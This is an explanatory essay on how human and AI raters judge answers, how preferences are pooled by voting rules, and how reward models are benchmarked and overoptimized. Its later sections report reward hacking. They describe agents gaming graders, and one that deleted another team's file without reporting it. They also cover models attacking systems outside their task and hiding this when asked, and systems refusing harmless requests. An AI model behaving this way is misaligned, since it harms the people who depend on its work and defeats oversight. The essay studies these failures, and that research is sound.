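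OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by June 2026, and that the company turns their feedback into rubrics. In one evaluation, a panel of physicians rated answers from its GPT-5.5 Instant model above answers that other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access. This result is impressive, but it reflects the panel's judgment of the answers, and nobody followed what happened to patients who received them.

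### AI systems as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI systems in their place. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles, and its choices help train the reward model. HealthBench also uses an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to decide whether answers meet the physicians' criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

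Several studies have compared AI raters with people. *TaP* (2025) used pairs of AI answers, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether AI answers broke a given rule, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) asked which of two research ideas was better:

| Study | People with each other | AI with people | AI with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Nearly 80% | About 80–90% | Over 90% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 89% | 87% | Not compared |
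| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 44% | 64–65% | 82% |

The low figures for research ideas are partly due to ties, since people and AI raters seldom preferred opposite ideas. AI raters agree with each other more than people do, but this doesn't make them more accurate. They learn from much the same text, so, like two vets who have read the same laboratory report, they may not be judging independently.

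AI raters do worse at predicting what a particular person wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI rater that could see the participants' personal information predicted only 59.6% of their clear preferences, while a model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. The AI rater and other automatic raters favored personalized answers much more often than the participants did. An AI rater may therefore avoid a tired person's carelessness but still have a consistent bias, which a developer would then train into the next system.

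Averages can hide such errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) combined the judgments of three AI raters on 100 pairs of answers from two models. The AI raters preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time, but on individual pairs the AI raters and the people agreed only 74% of the time.

Some biases are easy to test for. For example, swapping the order of two answers should never change the verdict. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders in only 72–76% of comparisons of significance and clarity. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at least 89% of comparisons of novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. AI raters can also prefer their own answers, which Wang and colleagues cite as a weakness of earlier data sets that relied on GPT-4 instead of human raters.

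Rubrics seem to help AI raters as well as people. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from an AI rater with a rubric correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for one without. The comparison involved only two physicians and, judging by the reported significance levels, about 50 cases.

Even with the same rubric, the choice of AI rater can change the result. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 31B instead of GPT-4.1 to grade one model's HealthBench answers. The model scored 6.9 points higher on the full test than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest part. Differences in how the researchers ran the model may explain some of the increase. Yet Gemma agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other, so good average agreement doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for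 a particular conversation and stricter on general ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking AI raters against physicians separately for each criterion, which would expose differences like these.

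## Combining people whose values differ

Analysts combine experts' estimates to reduce error. If one vet says that 15% of pigs with swine fever have tear marks and another says 95%, at least one of them is wrong. But two patients who disagree about how bad it would be to delay cancer treatment may both be right, each about themselves, so analysts need a different reason for combining values like theirs.

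Cooke's performance weights don't work for values, because nobody can write seed questions about values with known answers. Equal weights are still possible, but choosing them is a moral judgment that everyone's preferences should count the same, whereas an analyst combining probabilities can test whether equal weights give accurate results. Someone also has to decide whose preferences to include. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers might want to give more weight to experienced raters. That makes sense when raters are checking facts, but it is hard to defend when they are stating their preferences.

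Discussion can still correct the factual beliefs that preferences often rest on. But when a group comes to agree about values, no later outcome can show whether its members changed their minds for good reasons or gave in to the most confident speaker.

People also have more reason to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but it only works when there is an outcome to check them against. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three raters whose honest scores for an answer are 3, 6 and 6, an average of 5. If the first rater says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that rater wanted. The median would remove this incentive, because it stays at 6 either way.

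### One score for opposed groups

If half of all raters always prefer answer A and the other half always prefer B, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the 50% preference rate into a score gap of ln 1 = 0, so the reward model gives both answers the same score. It would also do this if every rater were indifferent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that telling these two cases apart requires at least two comparisons per person and certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

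Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but raters vote four to one against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous.

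### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Training settles on scores for which, for every answer i,

Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = Σ P(i preferred to j)

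where both sums run over the other answers j. The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of other answers. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores and the Borda counts must put the answers in the same order.

This order can differ from majority rule. Suppose that C is a clumsier version of B. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A:

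| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Learned score, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score. Its scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda count favors compromises over answers that divide people, while critics complain that it favors bland answers. But B wins here only because C, a worse version of B, is on the list. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%, and adding C is no reason to think that B is better than A. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen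 in training. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but it requires a definition of "close".

The three raters who favor A could also make A win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's Borda count to 40%.

Some developers replace the ratings of each pair with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule, even though it may look like removing noise, and in the example it makes A win.

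The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse.

Other voting rules have problems too. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known rules each produce a different winner. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each person's ranking is consistent. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking must either copy one person's ranking or break at least one of a few reasonable conditions. These include respecting unanimous preferences and comparing two options without regard to a third. Conitzer and colleagues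 therefore want developers to choose a voting rule deliberately. For example, a developer could have several people rank the same answers, then combine their rankings with a stated rule before training the reward model.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

A rater's choice between two answers mixes beliefs about facts with values. It seems better to ask for probabilities and utilities separately, pool each, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this can't work under four conditions:

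- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
- If all members give the same probability, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

The only procedures that satisfy all four always take the group's probabilities from one particular member.

Consider two people deciding whether to go ahead with a plan. The first thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening, and will gain 1 from the plan if it does and lose 1 if it doesn't. The second puts the chance at 10% and has the opposite gains and losses:

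| | Probability of event | Utility if it happens | Utility if it doesn't | Expected utility of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Second person | 10% | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average of both | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the alternative is certain to give each person a utility of 0.1, both prefer the plan, but a judge who averages their probabilities and utilities rejects it. Using the first person's probability of 90% isn't enough, because the averaged utilities still make the plan worth 0. The judge must also give more weight to the first person's utilities, and if the alternative is worth 0.79, that weight must exceed 99% for the judge to accept the plan.

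Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, replies that the group has no reason to respect this kind of agreement. In one of his examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. They agree on the bridge only because they disagree about both facts and values, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

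The reply is convincing for our two people. Whatever happens, the plan gives one person 1 and takes 1 from the other, so together they gain nothing, whereas the alternative would make both better off than doing nothing. One could still let them go ahead if the risk is theirs to take. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make a similar point about two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win. They argue only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should forbid it.

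Gilboa and colleagues required the group to follow unanimous judgments only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They proved that a group meets this weaker condition exactly when its probabilities and its utilities are both weighted combinations of its members', so averaging is possible under this condition.

Averaging may still be a poor way to pool the beliefs, as it was for the two vets who had seen separate tests. In a more extreme case from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, and each sees only their own. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would also have to be white. If both people say 10%, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even, but the average of their answers is still 10%. *Fully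 Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) showed that a group whose beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule as evidence comes in should average its members' utilities but combine their probabilities by multiplication.

Spurious unanimity can also affect the training of AI systems. Two raters might both prefer an answer that encourages workers to strike, one because he wants higher wages and expects the strike to succeed, the other because he wants to weaken the union and expects the strike to fail. A data set of comparisons would record only that they preferred the same answer.

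### Experts for probabilities, patients for utilities

In medicine, beliefs and values can be kept apart by having doctors supply the probabilities and patients supply the utilities. Suppose the first person in our example is the doctor and the second is the patient. The patient wants the plan only because he thinks the event is unlikely. With the doctor's probability of 90% and the patient's utilities, the plan is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. This procedure also rejects a plan that both people want, which is the right decision if the doctor's probability is correct.

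The arrangement works well because the patient bears most of the consequences and the doctor's probabilities can be checked. When an AI system answers millions of people, there is rarely one person who bears most of the consequences. Its rules on political persuasion, for instance, also affect people who never use it. Even with perfect probabilities, a developer would have to combine the values of everyone affected and face the same choice of voting rule.

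Experts could estimate what would happen under each proposed rule, and the people affected could then say which results they prefer. This division would improve on asking raters which answer is better, because it would separate claims that someone can test from those that no outcome can settle. But the experts would have to keep their own values out of the probabilities, which doctors don't always manage, and deciding which risks are acceptable goes beyond supplying probabilities.

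### Asking the public for principles

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with Anthropic on a way for the public to write principles for an AI system. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample matched the population by age, sex, income and region, but participants were screened for some familiarity with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

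A program sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other:

| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

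The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this criticism, but it protects only the groups that the program finds, so a small minority spread across both groups could lose every vote.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so the results don't show that the public got the behavior it asked for.

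*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares principles based on people's reasons and values with principles that an earlier method inferred from preferences. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the first set. Models trained on the two sets scored about the same on benchmarks, but the one trained on the first set emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, and less often on political or sexual content and on criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the AI model interpreted the document, and the company notes that earlier training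 on human preferences probably influenced the model's ranking.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. In its internal review, it considered risks that participants couldn't see in single answers, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. This resembles the medical division of labor, except that the company judged both how likely the harms were and whether they were acceptable. It also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they wanted.

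Companies still write the main documents themselves. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 as a statement of the company's own intentions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Keeping several viewpoints

Participants in OpenAI's study also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results in two forms in *CoVal*. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of them conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context and others wanted no religious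 commentary. The core version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the group's dominant views.

The researchers tested both versions with 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They combined these rankings by averaging each answer's position, which is equivalent to a Borda count. Scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the combined ranking's order for about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predicted a compromise better than they predicted what any one person wanted.

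A reward model can also keep some of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, using data in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their ranges, and it judged helpfulness almost as well as the ordinary model. The conflict in this data came from two sets of instructions, not from people with opposed values. If the raters had opposed values, ranking by the low end would come close to giving a veto to whoever disliked an answer most.

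Halpern and colleagues describe training several reward models, each with consistent preferences, so that together they reproduce the split among raters. If half the raters preferred answer A and half preferred B, one model would prefer A and the other B. The AI system could then present both answers, choose between them at random, or give each user the one that fits their stated views. The last option may please users most, but it could reinforce what they already believe. Some decisions can't be split, because even if two hospitals used different rules for allocating kidneys, each kidney could go to only one patient.

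## Checking a learned model of values

Developers can check a reward model's forecasts against people's choices, but they first have to decide whose judgment should count as correct.

### What to compare the model with

The easiest test is to hold back some ratings during training and see how many of them the reward model predicts. Disagreement between raters limits how well any model can do. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between raters in a well-known data set from Anthropic. If two independent raters agree that often, even a perfect model could predict at most about 75% of single ratings, because 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. The test also can't detect a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

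Asking people again after they have reflected on a question should produce answers closer to what they value, but it takes much more time per answer, and none of the benchmarks below include this step.

Experts can catch mistakes that other raters miss. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counseling conversations, using counselors' replies as the reference. Reward models that ranked higher on this test also tended to select replies worded more like a counselor's. The correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for rankings on a general benchmark. Judging by the significance levels, the comparison included only nine reward models, too few to tell the two correlations apart. A reply can also be worded like a counselor's without helping the client.

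Later outcomes, such as harm or regret, are the closest thing to an operation that confirms a diagnosis. For example, people don't need to vote on whether an AI agent deleted files that its user needed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and classes 17.1% of them as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often agents do well. Regret can also mislead, because a sensible operation can go badly. Many answers, such as those about politics, have no later outcome to show whether they were good.

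### When the grader also supplied the answers

Pathfinder's expert supplied both its probabilities and its gold standard, and AI models now often fill both roles. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied how often AI judges choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. On one benchmark, it found wrong reasons behind 1.7% of its own correct choices. The next lowest figure was 3.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini may have been the best judge, but this design would favor it even if it wasn't. The researchers also compared Gemini's grading with people's, which makes the results for the other judges more credible.

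In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the scores used in training. GPT-5 did most of the grading for the "true" reward, but GPT-5-mini graded parts of it too. A grading mistake that both models make would look like an improvement on both measures.

One way to avoid needing a judge is to test for behavior that a program can detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted shortcuts in coding tasks so that software could record when an agent used one. This method only works for behavior that leaves a definite trace, so it can't be used to check whether advice was considerate.

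### Benchmarks for reward models

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe one of the main tests. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These were the results of the best model when the benchmark came out:

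| Part of the test | What the reward model must recognize | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | A correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | The right decision about whether to help | 96.7 |
| Focus | An answer that stays on topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | Several equally correct answers, such as the colors of the rainbow | 81.2 |
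| Average | | 84.1 |

Facts or a stated rule can settle most of these questions. Malik and colleagues chose them partly because preferences are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model recognizes mistakes, but gives little evidence of how well it weighs one value against another. The factual labels are also partly circular, since they came from two language models that agreed with each other, and the researchers only spot-checked the labels.

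The scores predict some uses of a reward model better than others. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They then used each of 17 reward models to train an AI system. Models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good systems. Some of the highest scorers hardly helped, and most of these were built from a different language model than the system they were training.

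Other researchers have found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, the systems trained with higher scorers on the original RewardBench tended to be worse. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a small reward model's scores rose during training mainly because it encouraged longer answers, while a model about ten times as large kept answer lengths much more stable.

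Lai and colleagues compared two AI judges that scored 88.5 and 87.9 on a version of RewardBench 2 that uses pairs of answers. The system trained with the lower-scoring judge kept improving, while the system trained with the higher-scoring judge got much worse, even though its reward kept rising. The higher-scoring judge had given wrong reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for the other. In the researchers' example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A system trained by such a judge could learn to use bullet points instead of sympathy. Wrong reasons are a plausible explanation for the decline, but two judges are not enough to confirm it.

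Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made a larger comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using AI systems that write stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered directly, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the direct judges produced better writers. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Another AI model, trained on Reddit votes, measured the quality of the writing. It matched 79% of the votes held out from its training, but those votes were on stories by people, and it may be less reliable on stories by AI systems trained to score well with a judge. A smaller follow-up with a different AI model as the measure was inconclusive.

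An accurate judge can be a poor trainer if it gives every answer nearly the same score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that did well on a fixed test but gave almost identical scores to all four answers in each group the researchers examined, so the system being trained could learn little about which answer to imitate. A smaller judge, whose scores varied more, trained a better system.

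Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's preferences when the answers are otherwise about equally good. It reports that its scores track the quality of trained systems more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) turned reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 into probabilities and measured their calibration. As with human forecasters, well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but not always.

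### Why training finds the errors

Diagnostic networks often gave good answers even when their probabilities were rough, because many of the errors canceled out. Nobody was searching for patients whose symptoms the network would misdiagnose. Training against a reward model, however, searches for answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

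Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Its average error is about zero, but it overrates the top-scoring answer by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 answers, it overrates the top one by about 3.9.

This does no harm if the answers really are equally good. If their quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top answer out of 100 scores about 3.5 above average. The share of this that is real is

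variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors) = 1 / (1 + 1)

The chosen answer is therefore about 1.8 better than average, half of what its score suggests. Choosing from more answers would still give a better result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an error that raises every score equally does not change which answer is chosen. Optimization makes answers worse only when the errors favor bad ones.

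For example, suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly. The remaining one uses a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is −5. Picking the answer with the highest score gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that one uses the trick | Average score of chosen answer | Average quality of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
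| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

This reward model would be right about 99.8% of the time on a test with random pairs of answers. Its score also keeps rising as the answers get worse, so watching the score would not reveal the decline.

### Experiments on overoptimization

Researchers call this pattern overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the smaller models by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

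With both methods, the small model's score went up while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the formula

score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the system's usual answers, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

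The experiment shows what happens when one model imperfectly imitates another. The problem could be worse when a model imitates human judgment, because the small models in the experiment were built much like the large one and may have shared some of its blind spots.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found it in systems that answer questions about images, which earned higher rewards while doing worse on a separate check. Some refused harmless requests, and others earned points for evidence by mentioning objects without basing their answers on the image.

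A program that tunes only the instructions given to an AI system can also raise the system's score without making it better at its task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which new instructions raised the match between a system's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

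Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the system from its starting point. The experiments fitted this well, although for the smallest reward models log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Either way, each tenfold increase in data helps, but it takes ever more comparisons to get the same gain.

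### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. These are some of the tracker's results, including figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

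| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to show that frequent cheating is avoidable. But the test has only 25 scenarios, and a model that rarely cheats on it may still cheat in other situations.

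The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each tested in 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks. Some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task, and they didn't always admit it when asked.

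Badly encoded human judgment is only one possible cause of cheating. Developers often train agents on tasks that a program grades, and an agent can learn to exploit a faulty program even if no rater made a mistake. Instructions can also be unclear or impossible to follow. In one of the institute's tests, a setup error made the task unsolvable, and the model kept trying until it contacted outside internet services and set off a security alert. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, and not just on how capable it is. The cheating rates are therefore evidence that a model can score well without behaving as intended, but they don't measure how much of the problem comes from raters or reward models.

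### Reducing the damage

Several remedies for overoptimization resemble methods from expert elicitation. For example, averaging reward models is like pooling experts. If four models make independent errors, averaging their scores halves the standard deviation of the error, and the top answer out of 100 is overrated by about 1.25 instead of 2.5. But reward models trained on the same ratings tend to make the same mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

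A reward model can also give a range for its scores, as the London cardiologists did for their estimates. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* produces many possible scores for each answer. Its decisions improved when Wang and colleagues had it skip uncertain cases or ranked answers by the low end of their range. If one answer scores 5 give or take 3, and another scores 4 give or take 0.5, the second is the safer choice. This won't help if the model scores a trick too highly and gives it a narrow range.

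Limiting optimization has no close counterpart in elicitation. In the example with the trick, choosing from 100 answers gives a better result than choosing from 1,000. Another way to limit optimization is to penalize a system for moving away from its starting point, as was also done for InstructGPT. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, and didn't improve the best result they could reach. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests increasing optimization roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

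*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong goal tends to cause a catastrophe. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount prevents this and still produces valuable results. The proof doesn't establish where that limit lies for a real system.

Developers need fresh ratings to find the right place to stop, because the reward model's score doesn't show when quality starts to fall. This is like updating the cardiologists' estimates as new babies arrived. Fresh ratings can also correct the reward model. In the example, raters who compared random pairs would see the trick in only one pair in 500, but it would appear in 63% of the answers chosen from 1,000. Raters who saw those answers could mark the trick down, and the developer could then retrain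 the reward model. This works only if raters recognize the trick, and they might not if it consists of confident claims they can't check.

Researchers can also look for errors by testing unusual cases, as the builders of the airport network did when they imagined an airport with no passengers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models give lower scores to answers with deliberately inserted errors and to polished but weaker answers. In scores reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), two earlier models from the developer Skywork were right for 42% and 49% of pairs on the hardest part, no better than guessing. A later Skywork model, trained on 40 million pairs, reached 93.5%, which suggests that reward models can learn to handle a known weakness.

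But a published test becomes less useful once developers start training for it. Malik and colleagues suspected this had happened with the original RewardBench, on which many leading models scored at least 20 points higher than on its successor. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason.

Asking for reasons may catch mistakes that don't show in the final choice, as it does in the Sheffield method. Lai and colleagues trained one judge only to choose the right answer and another to give the right reasons as well. Training on reasons cut the share of correct choices with wrong reasons from 29.0% to 14.6% on RewardBench 2, and AI systems trained with such judges did better on tests of science, coding and following instructions. Those improvements are stronger evidence than the drop in wrong reasons, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges' reasons.
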